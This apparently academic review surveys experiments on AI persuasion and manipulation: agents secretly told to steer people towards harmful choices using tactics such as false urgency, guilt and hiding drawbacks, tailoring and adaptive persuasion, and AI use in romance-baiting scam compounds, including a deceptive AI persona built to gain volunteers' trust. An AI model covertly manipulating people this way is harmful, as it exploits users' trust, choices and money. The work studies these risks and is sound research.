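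The researchers gave the model the same menu of tactics for both kinds of aim, so the tactics alone cannot explain the difference. They suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial statements, so their agreement could not rise much. That seems likely, and it means the result does not show that bad aims are inherently more persuasive than good ones. The experiment also cannot show what the tactics added, because no group talked to an agent with a hidden aim but no tactics.

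The researchers report an average shift of 5.8 points across the four groups with a hidden aim, but the averages for the individual groups imply about 4.2 if the groups were of similar size, which the design suggests they were.

### What a list of tactics adds

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the tactics agent caused slightly fewer harmful shifts than the aim-only agent in both kinds of decision. With 111 to 123 decisions per group, the experiment was too small to measure these differences precisely. If the decisions were independent, the true effect of the tactics on financial decisions could be anywhere from 14 points fewer harmful shifts to 11 points more. The uncertainty is actually greater, because each person made three decisions and one person's answers tend to be similar.

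In the financial decisions, the good option's average rating fell by 1.3 points after a conversation with the tactics agent and by 0.6 after one with the aim-only agent. In the emotional decisions, the tactics seem to have hindered the agent, since the harmful option it promoted gained 0.6 points with the tactics and 1.4 without them. No difference between the two groups' final ratings remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

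Sabour and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tactics strengthened the manipulation in financial decisions, because the tactics agent's results differed more from the neutral agent's (d = 0.84 for the good option) than the aim-only agent's did (d = 0.59). The data do not establish this, because two groups can differ from a third by different amounts without differing reliably from each other.

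The larger experiment by Akbulut and colleagues gives a firmer answer. They told one version of the model to pursue its aim using specific manipulative cues, and gave another version the aim alone. They then counted two kinds of belief change. People who began on the model's side, or were neutral, counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. People who began on the other side counted as switched if they crossed the midpoint. The published counts give these percentages:

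| Belief change | Cards | Aim only | Aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The tactics made a statistically significant difference in three of the six rows: strengthened beliefs about investment, and both kinds of belief change about health. They did not significantly change what people did. For example, whether or not the model had instructions to manipulate, 15% of participants in the policy studies gave up part of their bonus for a cause, and about 60% in the investment studies staked extra money.

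The health results are hard to interpret because the aim-only model was unusually weak on that subject. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the model with tactics and more than 4 for both models in the other two subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health made the model follow its instructions closely and become dull to talk to. If so, the instruction to use tactics may have helped mainly by making the model livelier. The aim-only model was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, so the two versions may have differed in honesty as well as in tactics.

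The tactics may have helped even in the nine comparisons that showed no significant difference. Each row of the table has only 480 to 690 people per group, too few to detect a gap of 4 points reliably, and the group that met the model with tactics scored at least as high on all twelve measures. Because each person counted towards only one row, the rows can be added together. About 55% of people moved as intended when the model had tactics, compared with 49% when it had only the aim. Without the health studies, the figures are about 55% and 51%. The combined gap is unlikely to be chance, but the researchers did not plan this analysis. It is therefore only a hint that tactics add a few points to an effect that comes mostly from the aim and the conversation.

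Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons across measures. For instance, they were more willing to commit money in the health and policy studies, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. A small average effect of tactics could therefore be larger or smaller in countries that nobody has studied.

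### Which tactics the agent chose, and who noticed

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the tactics agent tended to use pleasant methods. It most often associated the harmful option with good feelings, doing so in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases. When discussing purchases, it more often steered attention away from drawbacks (23%, against 14% in the emotional conversations) or presented them as advantages (16% against 9%). False urgency appeared in 3% of replies about purchases and almost never in the emotional conversations. Appeals to guilt were twice as common in the emotional conversations, but appeared in only 5% of replies there.

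The agent therefore fitted its tactics to the topic without being told which tactics suited which topics. This is a weaker ability than adaptive strategy selection. A person writing a script would also be more likely to mention a deadline when the topic is fitness trackers than when it is a quarrel between friends. The tally does not show whether the agent changed its tactics when a particular participant resisted.

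Few participants mentioned an ulterior motive or other sign of influence when Sabour and colleagues asked for open comments afterwards. Among those who discussed purchases, 11 of 38 did so about the tactics agent, 5 of 38 about the aim-only agent, and none of 40 about the neutral one. In the emotional conversations, the counts were 4 of 41, 3 of 37 and 1 of 39, respectively. These counts may be too low, since the researchers never asked directly whether the agent had been trying to influence people. Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative agents helpful.

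The difference between 11 and 5 could be due to chance, but Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model would predict it, because an agent that flatters and hurries a customer reveals more about its purpose than one that simply recommends a product. If that explains the difference, tactics may persuade some people while alerting others, and the two effects could average out to near zero.

### The gap between using tactics and changing minds

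In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 8.8% of the aim-only model's replies contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues. When the researchers told the model to use such cues, the share rose to 30.3%, but none of the four policy outcomes changed significantly.

Cues differed in how they related to belief change. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

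The researchers did not assign cues to conversations at random, so the model may have turned to fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting, as may have happened in the Save the Children conversations. Blaming an out-group could likewise look more effective than it was if the model did this mostly with people who already shared the sentiment.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* found the same gap between tactics and belief shifts. GPT-4o's judgments of whether a conversation contained any of PersuSafety's unethical strategies had almost no correlation with the size of the person's belief shift (−0.02). An overall rating of the conversation's persuasiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.14.

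Part of this gap may come from poor measurement. Manipulative tactics are hard to recognise consistently, even for trained readers. Two people who labelled the tactic in 98 turns from those conversations agreed on 55%. Smith and colleagues, who built their own agent on the same design, had two team members label 100 replies. The two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model agreed with them hardly more than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The automated judge used by Akbulut and colleagues was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on difficult cases. If the labels are mostly noise, even a strong link between tactics and belief change would look weak.

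Labelling errors cannot explain everything, however. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned the instruction to manipulate, so their comparison of the two versions of the model does not depend on labelling each reply correctly. Even a crude judge could detect that the instruction changed the model's behaviour, but the outcomes in the policy studies hardly changed.

Training a model to use fewer manipulative cues may not make it much less persuasive, because a model with a hidden aim can persuade almost as many people with few cues as with many. Manipulation can still be harmful when it fails to change minds, since tripling the number of attempts increases process harm even if no more people change their minds.

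### A test of the tactics themselves

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) compared manipulative wording with neutral wording of similar meaning, rather than varying an agent's aim. Each of 120 participants completed twelve tasks in which they read an AI's response and decided whether to follow its suggestion. The manipulative responses used authority, emotional urgency, social proof or appeals to altruism, at three levels of intensity.

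In principle, this design isolates the effect of a tactic better than the other experiments do, because the content stays roughly the same and every participant sees both kinds of response. The researchers combined their measurements into a single index of vulnerability:

index = α₁C + α₂(1 − T) + α₃E

Here *C* is how often the person complied, *T* is a measure of trust, *E* is emotional reaction, and the α values are weights. Authority had the highest average score (0.58), followed by urgency (0.53), social proof (0.49) and altruism (0.46). Neutral wording scored 0.22. Authority's effects also faded most slowly over a week.

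The result is much weaker than these figures suggest, mainly because of what the index measures. It rises when *T*, the recorded change in a person's trust in AI, falls. A participant who saw through a message, refused the suggestion and lost some trust in AI could therefore score as more vulnerable than one who wasn't bothered. Emotional messages can also raise the index just by provoking emotion. The paper does not give the weights, so readers can't work out how much of the difference comes from compliance.

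The statistics also contain errors. The researchers report that the type of wording accounted for a large part of the variation in the index (a partial η² of 0.41), but their F statistic implies about 0.19. They also give two values, 0.71 and 0.90, for the correlation between the intensity of the manipulation and the index. The participants came from academic mailing lists and online professional communities. They responded to text prepared in advance, so the experiment did not test an agent that can answer back.

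The finding about authority is plausible, given the long history of experiments on expert sources. But this small study does not outweigh Moore and colleagues' finding that people changed their minds less when GPT-5's messages relied more on credibility. The study is better evidence that wording can affect people's reactions than that authority is the most dangerous tactic.

### Three explanations for the small effect

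The simplest explanation is that named tactics do little. A model that knows what it wants a person to choose can select the facts that favour it, leave out the rest and answer objections without flattery or false urgency. Large experiments on political persuasion, which also compare rhetorical strategies with plain information, support this explanation. It would mean that anyone who can give a chatbot a goal can manipulate people with it, and that knowledge of psychology adds little. However, the gains in the investment and health studies suggest that tactics sometimes matter.

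Another possibility is that models use the tactics whether or not anyone names them. Before each reply, the aim-only agent in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues had to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and likely weaknesses, and then pick a strategy. The tactics agent differed only in having the list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues counted tactics only for that agent, so nobody knows how much the aim-only agent flattered people or played down drawbacks.

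The figures from the policy studies suggest that the aim-only model also used manipulative cues, which may have blurred the comparison. If each of its replies had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of its five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). For the model with tactics, the share would be 84%. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, so the real shares are likely to be lower, but the experiment still compared a model that used some manipulation with one that used a lot. This can explain the lack of a visible effect only if the first few cues account for most of the persuasion. If each cue added something, moving from 37% to 84% of conversations should have had a visible effect.

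The studies may also have been too small or too short. Reliably detecting a gap of 4 percentage points takes roughly 2,500 people per group when about half of people change their minds. Sabour and colleagues had about 40 per group. Participants typically exchanged only five to eleven messages with the agent, all in a single session. Tactics that depend on a relationship, such as confiding in someone or asking for a small favour before a large one, may need days to work.

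The participants were probably also harder to exploit than many people in real life, because Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, as one of several safeguards. Lower self-esteem went with more harmful financial choices, but the study tested 27 characteristics for links to vulnerability in each of two domains and found two significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. So we can't tell from these data whether tactics do more damage to lonely, ill or anxious people.

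An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a group whose agent has the hidden aim but has manipulative cues filtered out of its replies. If the filtered agent persuades as many people as the others, tactics do little. If it persuades fewer, the aim-only agents had been relying on tactics they were not told to use. Human readers would have to check the filter, since the automated judges are unreliable on borderline cases. The experiment would also need thousands of people per group, and ideally several conversations with each.

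## Experiments on whether tailoring and adaptation make AI more persuasive

Every agent in the hidden-aim experiments could respond to its listener, so those results don't show how much responding contributed to persuasion. Other researchers have varied responsiveness more directly, mostly measuring its effect on political opinions. In the largest test, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Adaptation contributed somewhat to persuasion, but less than the amount of information a model supplied.

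### Conversation against a fixed message

In these experiments, chatting with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 pp (41%) more than reading a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 pp (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 pp and the conversations by about 10 pp, so a message that takes a minute to read had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute chat. The remaining third is probably an upper limit on what adaptation contributed, because the chats also gave people more time and more arguments.

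A conversation can persuade people only if they stay in it. Participants in these experiments averaged seven exchanges, although they could leave after two and still be paid. People whom a campaign contacts unexpectedly may be less patient than paid survey participants.

Smaller experiments have found less effect from tailoring and adaptation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no gain from live interaction, and *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found none. The second study randomly assigned 266 people to read a statement on a controversial topic, debate a standard chatbot, or debate a chatbot that had facts about their background. Participants' opinions barely moved. The chatbot's position moved much more, towards the participant's own, and both shifts were larger when the chatbot had facts about the participant.

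With about 90 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect a difference like the one in the 2025 work. It does show, however, that responsiveness can make a persuader less effective. Developers train chatbots to satisfy users, and a model that adjusts to each reply may concede the point. Exchanges where participants told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's position.

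### Facts known in advance

Early experiments suggested that tailoring could make AI much more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people on subjects such as exercise, environmental protection and charitable giving. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, ChatGPT's messages in these studies had more influence when they fitted the reader's preferences.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested the question in live debates. When GPT-4 had demographic facts about its opponent, it out-persuaded a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). Dalmiere and colleagues report the result as 81.2% higher odds. The two figures agree, because odds of 1.81 to 1 mean winning 64% of contests between otherwise evenly matched opponents.

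Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of tailoring in 2025. In the first, they put the participant's opening rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this material and nine further facts, such as age, education and party. In the third, they gave the same information to the reward model that chose among draft replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added as much as 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

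Much of the disagreement comes from what each team used as its comparison. The two-thirds figure compares a tailored AI with a human, so it also includes every other advantage the AI had. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, an AI told to supply information, with no profile of the listener, beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 percentage points. Comparing GPT-4 with and without facts about the listener isolates the effect of tailoring, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* lists 300 participants for each version in the Salvi experiment, far too few to measure a gain of half a point.

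Even without a profile, a chatbot gets information about its listener from what the listener types. The 0.43 pp is therefore the gain from knowing facts in advance, beyond what the conversation reveals. A fixed message can't use information from a conversation, which leaves more room for tailoring to help. But this can't be the whole explanation, because earlier work on microtargeting used fixed messages and also found no gain.

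The kind of personal information used to tailor messages also matters. Matz and colleagues fitted messages to people's preferences, whereas most of the political studies used demographics. This matches the older finding that knowing what people want helps a persuader more than knowing their age or gender.

The gain from tailoring donation appeals can vary even when the method stays the same. Caffier and colleagues found that posts written for a participant's demographic group raised more money than generic posts in their second study but not in their first. They suspect this is because the writers resembled their readers more closely in the second study. Posts written for the wrong group raised less than generic ones in both studies, which fits the earlier finding that a mismatch can do harm.

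### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The reward model in the 2025 experiments, which ranked draft replies by their predicted effect at each point in the conversation, is the clearest large-scale case of adaptation without named tactics. It had no list of tactics or instructions about when to change course. If conciliatory replies tended to work after angry messages in the training conversations, the model would score such a reply highly in the same situation, so its rules for choosing a reply are only implicit in its scores.

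Choosing replies this way added 2.32 pp for the open models, two versions of Llama 3.1. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. For leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 pp, with no gain in one experiment and 0.80 pp in another.

A simple approximation helps to explain the difference:

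gain ≈ r × s × m

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' real effects, *r* is the correlation between the predicted and the real effects, and *m* is how far the best of several drafts typically stands above the average one. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, *m* is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 to 20, as the team did between experiments, raises the gain by only about 15%. The spread of the drafts limits the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. They also drew each set of drafts from a single persuasion strategy. Drafts from several strategies would differ more, so they regard their figures as a lower bound.

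Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations worked much less well, adding only 0.26 pp, which could be chance. One likely reason is that a conversation can produce a large shift because the listener was easy to persuade, and copying its wording does not help persuade anyone else.

The reward model may have picked replies that would have worked on anybody, rather than replies fitted to the listener. In the value-of-adaptation formula, that would raise the value of the best fixed choice, not the benefit of matching. Giving it a profile of the listener added less than 1 pp, which is consistent with this. The selected replies also contained about 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. Across the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35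 of the 2.32 pp gain. The rest could come from better wording, better-chosen facts or a real fit to the listener. Researchers could separate these by hiding the listener's messages from the reward model and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### Named strategies

In the same experiments, the AI followed one of eight instructions in each conversation. The instruction to present facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.60 pp, which was 27% more than the 8.34 pp for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The second-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.37 pp.

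Two strategies did significantly worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any argument. Both depend heavily on learning about the listener, so they should suit an agent that adapts. Deep canvassing also uses much of a short conversation for questions, leaving fewer turns for arguments.

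One of the eight instructions described the other strategies and let the model use any or none of them. It trailed the instruction to use facts by at least 0.9 pp, the gap between that instruction and the runner-up. The plain instruction, which also left the model free to choose its tactics, trailed by 2.29 pp. Models told to use the best single tactic were therefore more persuasive than models that could choose as they went along. Some listeners may still respond better to stories or moral appeals, but the models did not identify those listeners well enough to make up for the facts they left out.

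The ranking changes when the outcome is an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models talk with British adults about one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign on a separate website, using their own name and email address. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised signing by 19.7 pp on average. The results for four of the eight strategies were:

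| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions the most but got the fewest signatures. Agents free to choose their own tactics got the most signatures, which is the best large-scale evidence that an adaptive agent can beat a fixed tactic.

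The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the model with free choice beat the best single tactic by 2.5 points, which may be within the margin of error. If the researchers divided the experiment's 9,950 responses evenly between eight strategies and a control group, each had about 1,100, and the margin of error for a gap between two strategies is about 4 points. Second, the model with free choice had instructions for every technique, and participants reported experiencing nearly all of them at above-average levels. The model may have used several techniques on everyone instead of choosing the one that suited each listener, and a script could also combine techniques this way.

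Across the conditions in each experiment, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing the petition (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Most experiments on tailoring and adaptation measure opinions, so they may be a poor guide to fraud and sales, where the persuader wants the listener to do something. Signing a petition is a small commitment, though, so these findings may not apply to handing over savings.

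### Why volume beats reading the listener

The 2025 experiments suggested that the number of checkable claims an AI makes strongly affects how much it changes people's opinions. Differences in that number explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

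In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this account by slowing the AI down. The AI's strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to appear within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

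The team then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 pp.

When the AI was held to human length and speed, with replies of about 55 words sent after about 92 seconds, the gap between it and the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7.

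The slower AI could still read every message and change its approach, and it kept people talking for just as long. If the AI had beaten the debaters by judging its listeners better, some of that advantage should have survived. The test isn't perfect, because the team changed reply length and speed together, and shorter replies also leave less room to address what a person has just written. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI out-persuades experts mainly by judging its listeners better.

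It is less clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, so listing many claims could have the effect of tailoring without requiring any knowledge of the listener. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, a possibility that led Petty and colleagues to doubt Chaiken's experiment in the 1980s.

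The number of claims seems to matter more for persuasion than their accuracy. Across 13 conditions in the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. In the 2025 study, instructing the March version of GPT-4o to use information cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary instruction. An agent that uses no psychological tactics can still misrepresent the facts, which is one of the things that makes persuasion manipulative.

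The amount of text may also explain why earlier studies found AI and people about equally persuasive. A December 2025 meta-analysis pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference between AI and human persuaders of g = 0.02, or 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to produce more text than a person. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the models were as old as GPT-3.

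When the meta-analysts considered the type of AI model, the topic and the format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations. But they fitted these three factors to only 12 results, and they warn that the statistical model may be overfitted. The format made no significant difference on its own. Comparing AI with people also can't show whether an AI that adapts is more persuasive than one that doesn't.

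The 2026 team also compared the AI with 18 professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. Conversations with the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with the fundraisers. The AI followed one fixed strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so its advantage did not require free choice of tactics. When the team offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

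### Switching adaptation on and off

Three smaller studies come closer to testing adaptation itself.

In the headset experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, the researchers switched on the instructions to adapt at the same time as the heart-rate and pupil measurements, because the chatbot rarely appeared to adapt with only one of them. In a preliminary test, judges who did not know how the researchers had produced each reply looked for signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion. They saw them in 251 of 252 judgements when the chatbot had both the measurements and the instructions, compared with 38 with the instructions alone and 7 with the measurements alone.

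So the combination clearly changed the replies, but nobody checked whether the chatbot had judged people's emotions correctly, and heart rate rises with excitement, annoyance and effort. This is one of the few experiments where the chatbot could not persuade people by writing more, because it was limited to two sentences at a time. People moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements and instructions. There were only 24 participants, and the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

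In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025) sent 54 people a daily message about exercise for four weeks. Each day, participants reported how confident they felt about exercising, how open they were to joining others, and whether they were more focused on gains or on avoiding losses. They also wrote a few lines about their day. The system then randomly picked one of five ways to produce that day's message, and participants rated the message from 1 to 5.

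| How the system produced the message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random type, fixed wording | 2.62 |
| Type chosen by a bandit algorithm, fixed wording | 2.76 |
| Type and wording chosen by a language model | 3.79 |
| The same, with the last ten days' history | 3.89 |
| Type chosen by the bandit, wording by the model | 3.79 |

The four types of message were a prompt to review recent activity, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, and a comparison with other people. Letting the bandit choose among them was barely better than choosing at random, with a gap of 0.14 that is about the size of its standard error. Ten days of history also added little. The large improvement came from having a language model write the message. Those messages were much longer than the fixed ones, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in length could explain some of the higher ratings.

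The bandit had a more basic limitation. In the formula it used, the expected rating is the sum of two parts, one for the person's state that day and one for the type of message:

expected rating = effect of state + effect of message type

The formula gives a person's state the same effect on all four message types, so state cannot change which type ranks highest. The algorithm could learn which type people liked best overall, for example that messages about benefits did well (they averaged 3.74, against 2.93 for messages about the downsides of inactivity). It could not learn that a discouraged person needs a different message from a confident one, because that would require a separate effect of state for each type. Song and colleagues looked for such differences in their own analysis and found none that were reliable. The experiment measured how much people liked the messages, and its before-and-after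 survey of motivation, which only 28 people completed in a usable form, showed no clear change.

The third study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can work out what a listener wants and use it to persuade them. It uses a game built around theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and want. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety, speed of development and public trustworthiness of AI, and the listener cares about each in a different way. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener knows only five. Revealing two particular facts wins the game, but revealing everything makes the listener choose another proposal, so the persuader has to ask questions first.

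In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, gave no other information and always chose the proposal that suited it best. Volunteers played the listener in the other two experiments, following values the researchers had assigned in the second and their own values in the third. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted.

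| Listener | Persuader | Won, listener's mind hidden | Won, listener's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Volunteer, assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Volunteer, assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Volunteer, own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Volunteer, own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When the program's values were hidden, o3 did no better against it than a persuader who reveals facts at random. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. Against volunteers whose values were hidden, o3 won about half of the games, asking an average of 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same disclosures would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Volunteers were easier to persuade partly because they mentioned what they cared about without being asked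 and were willing to go along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

This shows that a model can persuade people without the careful questioning that a skilled human persuader might use, which fits the results on volume. However, newer models may well be better at asking questions and planning. The result does not show that o3 tricked the volunteers, since they rarely chose badly.

The last column of the table shows a far larger gain from tailoring than the 0.43 pp in the political experiments. When o3 could see the volunteers' own values, it won 94% of games instead of 43%. But these figures come from only 18 and 23 games, respectively. The researchers had to discard more than half of the games because the volunteers' first choices did not match the values they had reported, and the gain is no longer statistically significant under looser rules for discarding. Still, tailoring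 plausibly helps more when the listener's values determine which facts help and which hurt. In most political conversations, nearly every fact on one side helps, so a model loses little by using them all.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments tests a model on the same people both with and without the freedom to change tactics. The petition experiment came closest to varying that freedom, but it used different people for each strategy and gave the freer model more material. The headset experiment used the same people, but the researchers introduced the measurements and the instructions at the same time. In the 2025 experiments, letting the model choose its tactics was less persuasive than the best fixed tactic, but the two conditions also differed in how many facts the model supplied.

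A cleaner test would have each participant discuss several issues with the model, because discussing an issue once could affect how they respond to a second discussion of it. The model would keep to one tactic on some issues and be able to switch tactics on others. Both versions would need the same facts and the same limits on length and time. The fixed version should use the tactic that works best on average, because beating a poorly chosen script would be only weak evidence that adaptation makes AI more persuasive.

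Even then, an adaptive agent might be more persuasive only because variety keeps people interested, as may have happened with the fitness reminders. A third version could test this by using the same tactics, in the same order, that the adaptive version had chosen for another participant. Its tactics would be just as varied but would not depend on the current participant's replies. If it worked equally well, a script that rotates its tactics would be as persuasive as the adaptive agent.

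The main obstacle to measuring the effect of adaptation is sample size. In the 2026 experiments, the comparison between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters used about 2,500 conversations and had a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. If adaptation adds no more persuasion than tailoring did, detecting its effect would take a margin about four times narrower, and so roughly sixteen times as many conversations, or 40,000. Testing each person in every condition would reduce that number, because people would be compared with themselves. Teams have already run experiments on this scale, so cost alone does not explain the gap in the research.

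## Trust built over days and weeks, and its use in romance fraud

Most of the experiments described so far ended within an hour, but some fraudsters spend weeks gaining a person's trust before asking for money. Experiments that short can't show whether an AI could keep up such a relationship, or whether trust that has grown over days leads people to do things they would refuse to do for a stranger.

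A few studies from 2025 and 2026 followed people for longer. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these to real crime. It deals with romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, mostly in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 held more senior roles, including manager, money launderer and AI specialist. The team also interviewed five victims. They found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry as a whole.

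The researchers divide the fraud into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the first, workers message many strangers and find out who has money and who seems lonely or receptive. In the second, they send friendly messages every day for weeks or months, using an invented life story that includes success as an investor. In the third, senior staff take over the conversation. They let the victim make a small profit, often allowing a real withdrawal, and then press for larger and larger sums.

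Workers learn the first two stages from playbooks. One Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue, but also being trained in personality types and in how to give the target "emotional value". The playbook sets the order of events and the worker fits the details to the target, so the method falls somewhere between a fixed script and an adaptive strategy.

Workers also use the conversation to select victims. They drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts, much as Herley's implausible email drives away everyone except the most promising targets. The victims who reach the final stage are therefore unusual, and their losses do not show how well the same weeks of friendly talk would work on an average person.

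In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The team worked this out from survivors' floor plans and staffing data that the division's personnel staff confirmed. They take it as the share of the labour that AI could readily take over, but other operations may divide the work differently.

### What the criminals use AI for

The team began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to hold several conversations at once.

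None of the insiders reported an AI that ran the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. This limits the argument that cheap AI conversation will transform fraud, at least where criminals can force people to work. Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and police raids on compounds to make AI more attractive to criminals.

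Criminals also keep the final stage for their most experienced people. The study's main text attributes this account to all 145 insiders, but in its codebook, 127 are recorded as describing a systematic handover. The final stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. It requires improvisation, attention to the victim's emotions, quick responses to resistance, and control of the fake investment site and the stolen money.

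One victim's account shows how a scammer can recover after the target becomes suspicious. The victim had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and asked for help managing the scammer's own account instead. The victim agreed, and gradually gave in. A script that repeated the original proposal would probably have failed. The account is one person's memory of a human scammer, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries succeed or whether an AI could manage them.

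### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to test whether an AI could handle the trust-building stage. Volunteers from a university community and its wider network agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university staff member and the other was an AI agent. The researchers described the experiment as a study of online relationships. An ethics board approved the deception, and participants learned about the AI only at the end.

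The agent had a persona with a job, a family and hobbies, and an agenda for each day. Its memory consisted of a summary of each earlier day and the 20 most recent messages. One component matched the pace and style of ordinary texting, and another judged whether the participant would welcome a new message after a long silence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while GPT-4o handled most of the summaries and management.

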